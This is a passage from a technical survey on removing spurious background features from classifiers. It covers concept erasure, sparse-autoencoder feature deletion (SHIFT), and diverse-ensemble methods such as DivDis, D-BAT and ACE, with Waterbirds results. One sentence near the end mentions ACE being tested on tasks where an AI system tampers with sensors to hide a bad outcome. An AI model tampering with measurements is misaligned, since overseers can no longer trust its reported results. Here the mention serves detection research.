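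r(z) = z − c · [c·Σ⁻¹(z − μ)] / [c·Σ⁻¹c]

where μ is the mean of z, Σ is its covariance matrix, and c lists the covariance of each entry with the background label. In effect, LEACE whitens the representation, projects out one direction, and undoes the whitening. (*MidSteer* (2026) proves that deleting a single steering direction, a common way to edit a network's behaviour, is the same operation when the representation is already white.) If bird and background are unrelated in the example, LEACE subtracts exactly b(0.6, 0.8) and leaves o(1, 0), so the object keeps its full length instead of 0.8.

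In skewed data, however, even a perfect object feature is correlated with the background, and LEACE has to remove that correlation too. Suppose z = (o, b), where o encodes the object and b the background, and the two match in 95% of images. The ideal deletion would drop b and keep o, but because their correlation is 0.9, LEACE returns (o − 0.9b, 0).

| Image | Ideal deletion | LEACE |
|---|---|---|
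| Waterbird on water | 1 | 0.1 |
| Waterbird on land | 1 | 1.9 |
| Landbird on land | −1 | −0.1 |
| Landbird on water | −1 | −1.9 |

All four signs are still correct, but a little noise would flip the two majority groups. Water now counts as evidence for "landbird".

Something similar happens in real representations. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2023) tests several deletion methods on a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Waterbirds. After INLP, LEACE and a related adversarial method, RLACE, the classifier did much worse on majority groups, such as landbirds on land, than on minority groups. In one heatmap made after INLP, the water behind a waterbird contributed to the label "landbird". In simulated data, LEACE left some information about the background feature in the representation. This can happen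 because an entry such as o − 0.9b is uncorrelated with the background in the skewed training data but correlated with it in balanced test data.

Computing μ, Σ and c with the four groups weighted equally avoids the problem if some minority-group images are available. But DFR could use the same images to fit the head directly, so the extra step is justified only if it does better than DFR in a comparison.

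*Joint subspace estimation* (JSE), Holstege and colleagues' own method, estimates the object and background directions together. It works as follows.

1. Fit two logistic regressions at once, one for the background and one for the label, with the constraint that their weight vectors are perpendicular.
2. Project out the label direction and fit both again. Repeat until no label directions remain, so that the background direction found last contains as little of the object as possible.
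3. Delete that background direction from the original representation, and start again to look for another.
4. Stop when a candidate fails either of two statistical tests. It must predict the background better than always guessing the more common type, and it must predict the background better than it predicts the label.

INLP has the first test but not the second, which protects the object information. In simulated data with 20 dimensions and a correlation of 0.8 between the object and background features, JSE found a single background direction and kept the object information, while INLP deleted directions that mixed the two. On Waterbirds and CelebA, JSE had better worst-group accuracy than the other deletion methods, especially when the correlation was strong. On a language task, it only matched the best of them. JSE assumes that object and background directions are perpendicular, which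 is false for directions such as (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Holstege and colleagues argue that when both subspaces have many dimensions, perpendicular parts can still carry most of the information.

Two other methods are meant to protect the object. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) starts from already fitted directions. In CelebA, for example, the directions for "beard" and "necktie" are similar because both are common in pictures of men. A penalty pushes the directions towards right angles, so that deleting one does less damage to the other. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes SPLINCE, which removes the covariance with the background while preserving the covariance with the label. The paper also points out that a nonlinear predictor may still recover what a linear method has erased. This matters mainly if someone later replaces a linear head with a larger network.

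### Complete correlation

Under complete correlation, the background labels are identical to the bird labels. In the example with overlapping directions, every training representation is then o(1.6, 0.8). The estimated "background" direction is (1.6, 0.8) divided by its length, or (0.89, 0.45), and its cosine with both the true background direction and the object direction is 0.89. Deleting it reduces every training representation to zero. Only birds on mismatched backgrounds keep a nonzero representation, and the training set contains none from which a head could learn to classify them.

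The theorem behind LEACE generalizes this result. Erasing the background requires water and land images to have the same average representation. These are also the waterbird and landbird images, so after the deletion no linear head can do better on the training images than a constant guess. SPLINCE cannot help because it would have to remove and preserve the same covariance. JSE's second test cannot succeed because no direction predicts the background better than it predicts an identical label.

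The estimate therefore needs information beyond the labels. In the image experiments below, this information comes from masks, people who look at what a feature responds to, or a language model that judges descriptions of features.

### Choosing latent entries with bird masks

To find which entries of z describe the bird, Darbinyan and colleagues combined bird masks with *attribution*, which estimates how much each pixel affects a given entry. They used an automatic segmenter to outline the birds in the Waterbirds training set. For each entry i and each image, they then computed

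sᵢ = (average attribution on bird pixels) − (average attribution on background pixels)

using absolute values, and averaged the result over the training set. An entry with a high score responds mostly to the bird. They kept the entries with the highest scores and fitted a linear head on those alone.

Darbinyan and colleagues also trained a linear autoencoder, which uses group labels instead of masks. It maps z to three shorter vectors: one that must predict the bird type, one that must predict the background, and one for everything else. A linear decoder must be able to reconstruct z from all three. A penalty keeps the bird and background vectors statistically independent. They repeated minority-group images until all groups had equal weight so that the penalty, unlike LEACE, didn't penalize the bird vector for the correlation between bird type and background in the training data.

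These are the results for a frozen ResNet-50.

| Input to the linear head | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,048 entries | 83.1% | 60.2% |
| 100 entries chosen with masks | 88.0% | 67.7% |
| 300 entries chosen with masks after a random rotation of z | 81.4% | 55.8% |
| First 20 principal components of z | 81.7% | 51.3% |
| Bird part of the autoencoder | 91.2% | 78.7% |
| First 20 principal components of the bird part | 93.9% | 81.7% |
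| All entries, trained on balanced images (upper bound) | 92.3% | 82.9% |

Having fewer inputs is not enough to explain the improvement, because choosing entries with masks no longer helps after rotation into principal components, which mixes the entries without losing any information. ResNet-50's original entries therefore separate bird from background, but only partly, since the best choice of entries still falls 15 points short of the upper bound.

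With DINOv2, choosing entries by mask made the classifier worse. DINOv2's scores varied less from entry to entry, so most of its entries probably mix bird and background. The autoencoder's bird part still helped, because the autoencoder can find a useful combination of mixed entries. But it needs images from all four groups, and those images are also enough to use DFR.

Using masks to choose entries requires no minority-group images, so the method could also be used under complete correlation, though Darbinyan and colleagues did not test that. A head fitted on the chosen entries would still use any background they contain, and judging by the 67.7%, they seem to contain quite a lot. Someone with masks for the whole training set would probably do better to train on composites.

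### Neural PCA and SpuFix

*Spurious Features Everywhere* uses human inspection in place of masks. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, its method takes the latent representations of that class's training images and multiplies each entry by the head's weight for the class. The entries of the resulting vector add up to the class score, apart from a constant. *Neural PCA* finds the principal components of these vectors, so that

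class score = α₁ + α₂ + … + constant

where αₗ is the contribution of component l. For hummingbirds, one component responds to bird feeders, which are clearly visible in 15% of the training images.

A person then inspected ten components per class. For each component, they saw the five training images with the largest contributions, heatmaps, and an image that an optimiser had made by starting from plain grey and increasing the component. They marked the component as spurious if the optimised image mainly showed something other than the class object and the training images and heatmaps agreed. Inspecting all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours. After a second person's check, 322 components in 230 classes remained.

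*SpuFix* subtracts the positive contributions of the marked components from the class score:

new score = old score − Σ max(αₗ, 0)

If the feeder component adds 4 to the hummingbird score, SpuFix subtracts 4, but if the component contributes −1, SpuFix leaves the score unchanged. This requires no retraining. To transfer the correction to another network, SpuFix finds the direction in that network's weighted representation that varies most closely with αₗ over the training images of the class.

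The researchers tested SpuFix on Spurious ImageNet, which has 75 photographs of each of 100 spurious features, all without the class object. The score is the probability that the classifier assigns a higher class probability to a test image of the class than to one of these photographs, averaged over the 100 classes. A classifier that ignores the spurious features should score close to 1.

| Network | Score before | Score after | ImageNet accuracy before | ImageNet accuracy after |
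|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 used to find the components | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| EVA-G/14 | 0.919 | 0.925 | 89.8% | 89.8% |

Part of the ResNet-50's improvement is to be expected, because the researchers found the test photographs by searching a large collection for high values of αₗ, the quantity that SpuFix subtracts. The other networks give a fairer test, and their improvements are consistent but small. None of the photographs contains the object, so the score does not measure whether the networks still recognise a hummingbird in an unusual place.

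Neural PCA can also miss a background that never varies, because it finds differences between images of the same class. If every cow stood on the same amount of grass, the grass's contribution would be part of the constant term, which SpuFix leaves unchanged. In practice the amount and look of the grass would vary, but the component might then capture only that variation.

### Removing singular vectors from CLIP

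One can also find background features in the encoder's weights, without using any images of birds. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, did this with a CLIP model, ViT-L/14. Each layer of this encoder has 16 attention heads (separate attention operations, unrelated to the classifier's head). An attention head copies information between patches and transforms it with a matrix W, which one can write as

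W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term takes the component of the incoming vector along one direction uᵢ, scales it by σᵢ, and adds the result to the output along another direction vᵢ. These directions are the *singular vectors* of W. The last four layers have 4 × 16 × 64 = 4,096 such terms.

CLIP places images and text in the same space, so Gentile and colleagues could describe each output direction as a combination of a few phrases from a large dictionary of concepts. One direction, for example, was described as a mixture of "ocean beach", "surf culture" and several places in California. They used a language model to flag the descriptions that were about backgrounds and set σᵢ to zero for those terms. They then classified Waterbirds images using text descriptions of the two classes, without training a head.

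| Edit | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of random terms removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole attention heads removed | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background terms removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The comparison with random removal is strong evidence that the descriptions identify something real. The advantage over removing whole attention heads is only 2.6 points, which could be sampling error if the worst group is one of the groups with 642 images.

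This method uses no training set, so its results can't be skewed by one, and it would find the same terms even if bird and background were completely correlated. But 70.6% is still far below the 91.3% that DFR reached with a CLIP encoder and balanced images. The edit also doesn't affect background information that reaches the output through other parts of the network. Gentile and colleagues did not refit a head, but one refitted on completely correlated images could learn to rely on that information.

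*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) instead deletes background concepts from the finished representation. It splits the 512-entry representation from a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32, into 50 concepts, identifies the background ones by comparing them with text descriptions, and rebuilds the representation without them. This improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%, again without training a head.

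Deleting too much can hurt performance. In *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025), worst-group accuracy rose as the edit became stronger, then fell because a different group became the worst one. Choosing the best strength usually requires a validation set with group labels.

### Sparse autoencoders and SHIFT

Singular vectors and principal components are limited in number by the size of the representation, and each may still combine several concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* allows many more features than z has entries, but only a few may be active for any one input. In its simplest form, it computes

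s = ReLU(W₁z + b₁)

ẑ = W₂s + b₂

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises ‖z − ẑ‖² + λΣ|sⱼ|, so the features s must reconstruct z while the penalty keeps most of them at zero. Each feature has its own direction in the representation, given by a column of W₂. Training needs no labels.

People usually interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. If these all show waves, the feature probably detects waves, and one can delete it by setting sⱼ to zero before the reconstruction.

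The clearest demonstration that deleting features can produce the intended rule under complete correlation comes from text classification. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) introduced the method, SHIFT, and tested it on classifying short biographies by profession, using a training set in which every professor was male and every nurse was female.

1. They fitted a linear head on Pythia-70M, a small language model. On balanced biographies, the resulting classifier predicted gender with 87% accuracy and profession with only 62%, although its training labels were meant to indicate profession.
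2. They trained sparse autoencoders on many parts of the language model and estimated how much each feature affected the classifier's output on the skewed training data. They kept the 67 features with the largest effects.
3. They inspected these features and judged that 55 of them had to do with gender, such as features that respond to female pronouns.
4. They set the 55 features to zero. Accuracy for profession rose from 62% to 89%.
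5. They refitted the head on the same skewed biographies, with the features still at zero. Accuracy rose to 93%, as high as that of a classifier trained on balanced data.

The method used no labelled counterexamples, so the missing information came from the people who judged the features. The autoencoders' training data may also have helped, because Marks and colleagues trained them on general text, which contains plenty of male nurses and female professors. Marks expects the biographies alone would have been enough to interpret the features, because a feature that responds only to "she" and "her" is easy to recognise even if every "she" is a nurse.

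Biographies are a favourable case for deletion because gender appears largely in separate words. In an image encoder, a feature may respond to a gull, to waves, or to the overall look of a seaside photograph.

### Sparse autoencoders on image encoders

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, tried deleting background features on Waterbirds. They trained autoencoders with 49,152 features on each layer of CLIP ViT-B/32. Without inspecting the features, they selected those whose average activation was at least a threshold τ higher on images with the spurious attribute than on images without it. They chose τ to maximize validation accuracy and classified images by matching them to text.

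Worst-group accuracy rose from 22.4% to 24.6% at the best layer, or about 14 more correct birds out of 642. It did not change at seven of the twelve layers. The researchers reported results for the best autoencoder at each layer, and selecting results this way tends to exaggerate small improvements. When they allowed other groups to lose up to 4% accuracy, the worst group reached 36.6%, which is still below chance for two classes. Deleting CLIP's original neurons in the same way had no effect. On CelebA, where hair colour was the spurious feature for predicting gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.1%.

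The selection rule may partly explain the weak result on Waterbirds. Most training birds over water are waterbirds, so a feature that detects webbed feet will also be more active on water images than on land images. The rule would delete it along with the features that detect waves. Joseph and colleagues suggest another reason, that diffuse features such as scenery become entangled with others as an image passes through the network.

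Rewriting a representation as sparse features does not by itself remove the background. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) fitted linear heads on sparse features without deleting any of them. With DINOv2, accuracy rose from 58.2% to 61.8% on ImageNet-A but fell from 75.2% to 66.3% on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and sculptures. Accuracy fell on both with CLIP, and on all the test sets with a ResNet.

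Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, used an autoencoder to restrict training instead. While fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet, they penalised the activation of features that had been inactive for an image before fine-tuning. Average accuracy on four shifted versions of ImageNet was 64.6%, compared with 64.5% for a simple penalty on any change in the representation. The difference was larger on shifted data from iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, where the method scored 38.1 versus 34.7. But the method keeps the features CLIP already has, including those for backgrounds.

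The features may also be less clean than SHIFT requires. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained an autoencoder on a ConvNeXt that classifies aircraft. Blurring the image regions where selected features were active lowered the classifier's evidence more than blurring random regions, so the features were active in relevant parts of the image. But some features responded to several things or depended on their context, and single features rarely decided the output. Gentile and colleagues also raise the concern that autoencoders trained on similar data can learn entirely different sets of features. A deletion that works with one autoencoder might therefore fail with another.

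None of these experiments repeats SHIFT's full procedure on images. That would mean training a head under complete correlation, finding the features with the largest effect on its output, having people judge them, deleting the background ones, and refitting on the same skewed images. Joseph and colleagues selected features differently, so their result is weak evidence against the approach.

### Classifiers that behave identically

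SHIFT is Marks's first answer to a more general problem. Call two classifiers f and g *behaviourally identical* on a set of inputs D if

f(x) = g(x) for every x in D

Suppose two classifiers give the same outputs on a dataset D, but only one decides in the intended way. The task is to identify that one without labelled examples from outside D. A cow classifier and a grass classifier pose this problem when every cow in D stands on grass. Their outputs can't show which is which, so the tester has to examine how they compute those outputs. The problem is easier if the tester has inputs on which the two classifiers disagree, even without labels for them.

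One objection is that inspecting features has the same problem as comparing classifiers, because people interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it, which is again judging by behaviour. If all the available images show cows on grass, a feature that is active on every one could mean "cow" or "grass", and the inspector cannot tell which. Marks accepts the objection for some cases. If one classifier detects true statements and another detects statements that well-informed people believe, the features for "true" and "believed by well-informed people" may be just as hard to tell apart as the classifiers. Marks therefore expects SHIFT to fail there with current ways of interpreting features. One proposed remedy is to interpret a feature by which other features it depends on and which it affects.

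The objection is weaker when the classifier's rule can be split into simpler features. Nobody could tell from the labels on the skewed biographies whether the classifier was detecting nurses or women, but a feature for the word "she" was easy to recognise. A classifier that detects grass instead of cows might similarly depend on features for green texture or a horizon, which a person could recognise in the corner of a picture, away from the cow.

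For ordinary backgrounds, it is easy to find photographs of the background without the object and of the object against a different background, such as empty meadows and cows in barns. These photographs need no labels from the original task. If a feature is active on the meadows and inactive in the barns, it represents grass or something that usually appears with it. This check does not work for a feature that responds only to the combination of cow and grass, and deleting such a feature would also remove part of the evidence for the cow.

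## Training ensembles whose members disagree, and choosing one

Unlabelled photographs of cows in barns can also help during training. One can train several classifiers that agree on the labelled images but disagree on the unlabelled ones, then label a few of the disputed images to see which classifier uses the object. This method requires no masks or description of the background, and it can work even when object and background are completely correlated in the labelled images. However, some of the unlabelled images must break that correlation, and the result depends heavily on how many do.

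### Armstrong's lions and huskies

Stuart Armstrong of Aligned AI explains the idea in *Different way classifiers can be diverse*, using a set of lion photographs and a set of husky photographs. Coat colour and snow versus dirt each separate the two sets, and the background plants or the shape of the nose might too. Armstrong wanted a collection of classifiers that works roughly like a basis in linear algebra. Each would be independent of the others, and together they could reproduce any reasonably simple way of telling the two sets apart. He considers four ways to get such a collection.

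1. Train the same network several times from different random starting weights, or on different subsets of the images. This is easy, but Armstrong expected nearly all the copies to end up sorting by colour.
2. Add a penalty that keeps the weights of two networks apart. Both networks might still sort by colour, computed in two different ways.
3. Take a further set of unlabelled images, such as photographs of many kinds of animal. Require the classifiers to agree on the lions and huskies but to differ on this set.
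4. Do the same with every conceivable image. In theory this would produce all the possible classifiers, but Armstrong considers it intractable.

In the discussion below the post, a reader proposed a fifth way, which is to learn a representation of the images without labels and judge how different two classifiers are by which parts of it they use. The reader thought that current methods would still benefit from extra, varied images. The approach also depends on how well the representation separates features. If every entry mixes animal and ground, two classifiers that use different entries may both depend on the ground.

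### Why different random seeds are not enough

Armstrong's expectation about random starts was right for strong shortcuts. Lee and colleagues trained a plain ensemble of two networks on Waterbirds without the minority groups, and it reached 34.8% worst-group accuracy. Using a few labels to pick the better network raised this only to 36.0%, so neither network had learned much more about the birds than the other.

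Changing the architecture doesn't help much either. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) reports that varying the seed, architecture and training settings had no effect on networks' reliance on simple features. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) trained a plain feed-forward network, a ResNet and a vision transformer on images where several cues each predicted the label, and found that the order of cues, from most to least relied on, was consistent across all three. On photographs of faces, the networks generally relied more on ethnicity than on gender, and more on gender than on age.

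*Deep Ensembles* (2019) found that networks with different random starts learn different functions, which is why averaging them works well. This is compatible with the previous finding, because two networks that both sort images by snow are still different functions if they make different mistakes on grey skies and wet sand. Averaging removes some of those mistakes.

*When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, shows that averaging stops helping when the backgrounds are too easy to memorise. Hidayat placed black digits on photographs and gave each digit class its own N backgrounds, so that the background alone determined the label. In the test images, the same backgrounds appeared behind the wrong digits. With very few backgrounds per class, a small network and an ensemble of eight both predicted the label that matched the background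 almost 100% of the time. With N = 4, the ensemble raised accuracy only from 37.5% to 42.1%. With N = 8, it raised accuracy from 71.3% to 88.4%, and the share of predictions that matched the background fell from 26.9% to 16.3%.

The members train independently, so each one should rely on the background as much as a single network does, and the improvement at N = 8 must come from averaging out their errors. The benefit also depended on the loss function. These networks minimised squared error, and with cross-entropy the largest gain at any N was 5.3 points. A lake or a forest is probably closer to the easy backgrounds, since a network can recognise one without memorising individual photographs.

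Averaging ensemble members and choosing one of them also call for different kinds of variety. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) found diminishing returns from encouraging ensemble members to predict differently when they are large models, because making each member more accurate improved the average more. That is a good reason not to force disagreement when the aim is an accurate average, but someone who will keep only one member needs only that one to be good.

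Armstrong's second proposal, keeping the networks' weights different, has done no better. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) tried an earlier method of this kind on images of paired digits and could not get a network that used the harder digit. They point out that two networks with different weights can compute the same function.

A stricter version compares gradients, which show how each network's output responds to changes in its input. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* penalises networks whose gradients point the same way. Lee and colleagues tested this on the four-picture collages that Teney and colleagues used to demonstrate underspecification. With 16 networks and tiny images, the ensemble learned to use all four pictures to some extent. When Lee and colleagues doubled the width and height of the images, it learned to use only the handwritten digit, and accuracy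 on the other three pictures was about 50%. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) adds that methods based on the input may work poorly when two features occupy the same area, as hair colour and hairstyle do.

### Three ways to make classifiers disagree

The third of Armstrong's proposals has worked better, and three methods implement it. All three train on labelled images in the usual way and add a loss on unlabelled images, but they define disagreement differently.

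Suppose every labelled husky is on snow and every labelled lion is on dirt. Then exactly four rules that depend only on the animal and the ground fit all the labels.

| Rule | Husky on dirt | Lion on snow |
|---|---|---|
| Go by the animal | husky | lion |
| Go by the ground | lion | husky |
| "Husky" if there is a husky or snow | husky | husky |
| "Husky" only if there is a husky on snow | lion | lion |

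The aim is a pair of classifiers that follow the first two rules.

**DivDis**, the method of Lee and colleagues, uses one encoder with two heads and trains them together. It minimises the *mutual information* between their predictions on the unlabelled images,

Σ P(a, b) · log[P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the average probability that the first head predicts a and the second predicts b, and the sum is over all pairs of labels. Mutual information is zero when the predictions are statistically independent, so that knowing one head's answer reveals nothing about the other's. If all four combinations of animal and ground are equally common, the animal rule and the ground rule are the only independent pair in the table. A head that labels every unlabelled image "lion" would also be independent of any other head, so a further term keeps each head's share of each label close to an expected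 share.

**D-BAT**, the method of Pagliardini and colleagues, trains separate networks one after the other. The first trains in the ordinary way. The second trains on the same labels and also minimises

−log[p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

averaged over the unlabelled images, where p and q are the probabilities that the two networks give to class 1. The expression in brackets is the probability that they disagree. If the first network goes by the ground, the animal rule is the only one in the table that contradicts it on both mismatched images. Pagliardini and colleagues prove this for two features that each predict the label perfectly, provided that the unlabelled images contain only the mismatched combinations. The proof assumes that the first network uses just one of the features. The last two rules in the table also contradict each other on every mismatched image, so D-BAT could produce that pair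 if the first network had learned a mixture.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) introduces **ACE**. Like DivDis, ACE trains two heads together, but it applies the extra loss only to the unlabelled images on which the heads already disagree most. The user sets a lower bound on the *mix rate*, the share of unlabelled images on which the two intended rules give different labels.

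For example, with 1,000 unlabelled images and a lower bound of 0.1, ACE assumes that the rules disagree on at least 100 images. There are two disagreement patterns: (0, 1), where the first head predicts class 0 and the second predicts class 1, and (1, 0). By default, ACE assigns 50 images to each pattern. One step then works as follows.

1. For every unlabelled image, compute the probability of each pattern. If the heads give 0.3 and 0.8 for class 1, pattern (0, 1) has probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and pattern (1, 0) has probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.
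2. Select the 50 images with the highest probability of (0, 1), and the 50 with the highest probability of (1, 0).
3. Treat the pattern as the correct answer for the selected images. If the image above is among the 50 for (0, 1), its loss is −ln 0.7 − ln 0.8 ≈ 0.58.
4. Update the network. The first head becomes surer of class 0 on this image, and the second becomes surer of class 1. The 900 or so images that ACE did not select have no effect on this part of the loss.

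In practice, ACE selects images from each small batch instead of the whole set and gradually raises the lower bound from zero. Small differences between the heads grow into distinct rules if the heads start out disagreeing on the right images.

Requiring both patterns also excludes the last two rules in the table as a pair, because they disagree in only one direction. But equal numbers are unrealistic for a dataset like Waterbirds, where mismatched landbirds greatly outnumber mismatched waterbirds. For such datasets, Daniels and colleagues rank the two patterns together and take the most probable cases overall. This no longer requires both patterns, so the loss alone can't exclude that pair.

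### What each loss assumes about the unlabelled images

The right pair of rules has a low loss only at some mix rates. The table below shows the losses for an ideal pair, in which one head assigns 99% probability to the correct animal and the other assigns 99% to the correct ground. It assumes that huskies and lions are equally common, and that snow and dirt are too.

| Mix rate | DivDis | D-BAT | ACE, lower bound 0.1 | ACE, lower bound 0.5 |
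|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 3.53 | 0.04 | 7.39 |
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 2.95 | 0.04 | 4.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 1.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The losses aren't comparable between methods, but a high value within a column means training will push the heads away from the right answer. DivDis suits a mix rate of 0.5 (or, with uneven classes, whatever rate makes the two rules independent), and D-BAT suits a rate of 1. ACE suits any mix rate above its lower bound, but a bound set too high forces the heads to disagree on images where they should agree.

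This explains the dispute over the first two methods. Lee and colleagues object to maximal disagreement because a classifier and its exact opposite disagree on everything while using the same feature. Pagliardini and colleagues object to mutual information because it is highest when two classifiers always contradict each other, so DivDis would treat them as having no diversity. Each objection is correct for the mix rate that suits the objector's own method.

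Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) confirmed the pattern in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, using Shah and colleagues' images of a digit above a vehicle. Both methods did best at the predicted mix rate and lost up to 30 points of accuracy at other rates. In Daniels and colleagues' tests on six image and text datasets, ACE with a bound of 0.1 was the best method at a mix rate of 0.1, and ACE with a bound of 0.5 was the best at mix rates of 0.5 and above.

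At a mix rate of zero, no method can work, because the unlabelled images repeat the training correlation. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves a related result for methods that compare several sources of labelled data. If the spurious feature behaves the same way in every source, the right features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. Once the sources differ enough, the number of images needed falls as the sources become more varied, in one setting in inverse proportion to the square of the variation. A few very different sources can therefore be more useful than many similar ones, and the same is probably true of unlabelled images.

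Waterbirds suits DivDis unusually well because half of its validation images are mismatched, and bird type and background are independent in them, as DivDis assumes. In a real deployment, only 5% of photographs might be mismatched. DivDis would then push the bird rule and the background rule towards independence, even though they should agree on 95% of the images.

### Results on Waterbirds and other images

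Lee and colleagues removed both minority groups from the Waterbirds training set and used the validation images without their labels. DivDis reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy, or 77.5% without the term that controls the share of each label, compared with 34.8% for the plain ensemble. AutoBackSwap reached 92.2%, but it requires someone to mark some of the birds.

The gains are less consistent on other datasets. On the usual version of CelebA, where the spurious correlation is incomplete, DivDis reached only 55.0% worst-group accuracy, while Just Train Twice reached 81.1% when tuned with group labels and 40.6% when tuned without them. Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on a natural shortcut in chest X-rays, where many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain in place. For patients without a drain, AUROC rose only from 0.717 to 0.737.

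In September 2025, Daniels and colleagues compared the three methods on ordinary Waterbirds, where 5% of the training images break the correlation. The table shows means and spreads. "Background accuracy" is how accurately the other head identifies the background.

| Method | Bird accuracy | Background accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, lower bound 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4% | 90.7 ± 1.1% | 70.9 ± 2.3% |
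| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2% | 72.9 ± 1.3% | 67.7 ± 8.1% |
| ACE, lower bound 0.1 | 88.9 ± 1.3% | 74.0 ± 3.6% | 53.9 ± 12.8% |
| Ordinary training | 84.7 ± 2.9% | 63.1 ± 2.9% | 51.1 ± 10.2% |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4% | 68.7 ± 1.5% | 33.1 ± 23.4% |

ACE's 3.2-point lead over DivDis in the worst group is well within DivDis's spread. The difference in background accuracy is clearer, and suggests that ACE separates the two rules more cleanly. DFR and AFR both exceed 90% accuracy in the worst group of the same dataset, so training models to disagree isn't the best use of the data when some labelled images already break the correlation.

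Those 240 labelled mismatched birds may even hurt these methods. The head that should learn the background is also trained on their bird labels, so it can't follow the background without making errors. When Daniels and colleagues gave that head background labels instead, worst-group accuracy rose to 75.6 ± 7.0% for ACE with a bound of 0.5 and to 50.3 ± 5.4% for D-BAT, but hardly changed for DivDis.

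D-BAT's result probably underestimates the method. Pagliardini and colleagues reported 88.7% average accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 86.0% for ordinary training. They gave the disagreement loss a weight of 0.0001, while Daniels and colleagues list a weight of 0.15 for Waterbirds. Half of the unlabelled images have matching backgrounds, and a large weight forces errors on many of them by pushing the models to disagree on every image.

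The encoder matters about as much as the loss. Benoit and colleagues found that replacing the best combination of architecture and pre-training with the second best could lower accuracy by 20 points. They could also make a simple network succeed while a ResNet-18 stayed at chance, or the reverse, by changing only the unlabelled images. A good result with one encoder and one unlabelled set is therefore weak evidence that another combination will work.

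### Choosing a head

Training produces two heads, but the data so far don't show which one uses the object. Lee and colleagues propose labelling the images on which the heads' predictions differ most. With two classes and confident heads, exactly one head is right on each of these images. If the head that uses the object is right on 90% of them and errors are independent, choosing the head that is right more often selects it with 90% probability after one label, 97% after three, and 99% after five.

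Labelling random images is less efficient, because images on which the heads agree don't help. At a mix rate of 5%, there is a 44% chance that 16 random images include none on which the two rules differ. Lee and colleagues give a number of random labels that is always enough to pick the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ:

m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

where Δ is the difference in accuracy between the best head and the next. For two heads with accuracies of 90% and 50% and δ = 0.05, this is 2(1.39 + 3.00)/0.16, or 55 labels. The formula is cautious. On the digits and vehicles, 32 random labels were enough in practice, and so was one label on a well-chosen image.

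Lee and colleagues use 16 chosen labels by default. Under complete correlation, DivDis with four labels did better than either DFR or ordinary training with 128 labelled images added. DivDis needs fewer labels because it uses them only to choose between two heads that are already trained. The comparison doesn't count the effort of collecting more than a thousand unlabelled images, half of them mismatched.

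Benoit and colleagues stress that if neither classifier has learned the right rule, no method of choosing between them can help. If the better head is right on only 10 of 16 labelled images on which the two heads disagree, it is unlikely to be close to an object-only rule. The chosen head still has to pass the paired swap test, since even the best bird head in the Waterbirds table above was wrong on 29% of its worst group.

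It is sometimes possible to choose without labels:

- **Heatmaps.** Lee and colleagues show one head's heatmap on the digit and the other's on the vehicle, and a single training image was enough to tell them apart. But these features occupy separate halves of the picture, and heatmaps are much less reliable when a bird stands in front of its background.
- **Cut-outs.** A paired swap test with a few cut-out birds should expose the background head.
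- **Knowledge of how the rules differ.** Daniels and colleagues also tested ACE on text tasks in which an AI system may tamper with sensors to hide a bad outcome. The sensors can then report success when there was none, but not the reverse. The right head is therefore the one that predicts failure whenever the two disagree.

The method's settings also have to be chosen, preferably without labels from the setting where the classifier will be used. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy on the labelled data worked well for tuning DivDis on ordinary Waterbirds. Daniels and colleagues argue that this fails under complete correlation, because a rule based on the background also classifies those data perfectly. For ACE, they recommend using the total loss on held-out labelled and unlabelled images, which tracked test accuracy almost perfectly.

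The same loss helps set ACE's lower bound. As in the table of ideal losses, it should stay low until the bound exceeds the true mix rate and then rise, so one can try several bounds and keep the highest one before the loss rises. This signal was very strong on artificial images and moderately strong on Waterbirds and CelebA. But Daniels and colleagues chose the threshold for a "rise" by looking at the true mix rates and test results, and they haven't tested the threshold on new datasets.

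### Disagreement over irrelevant features

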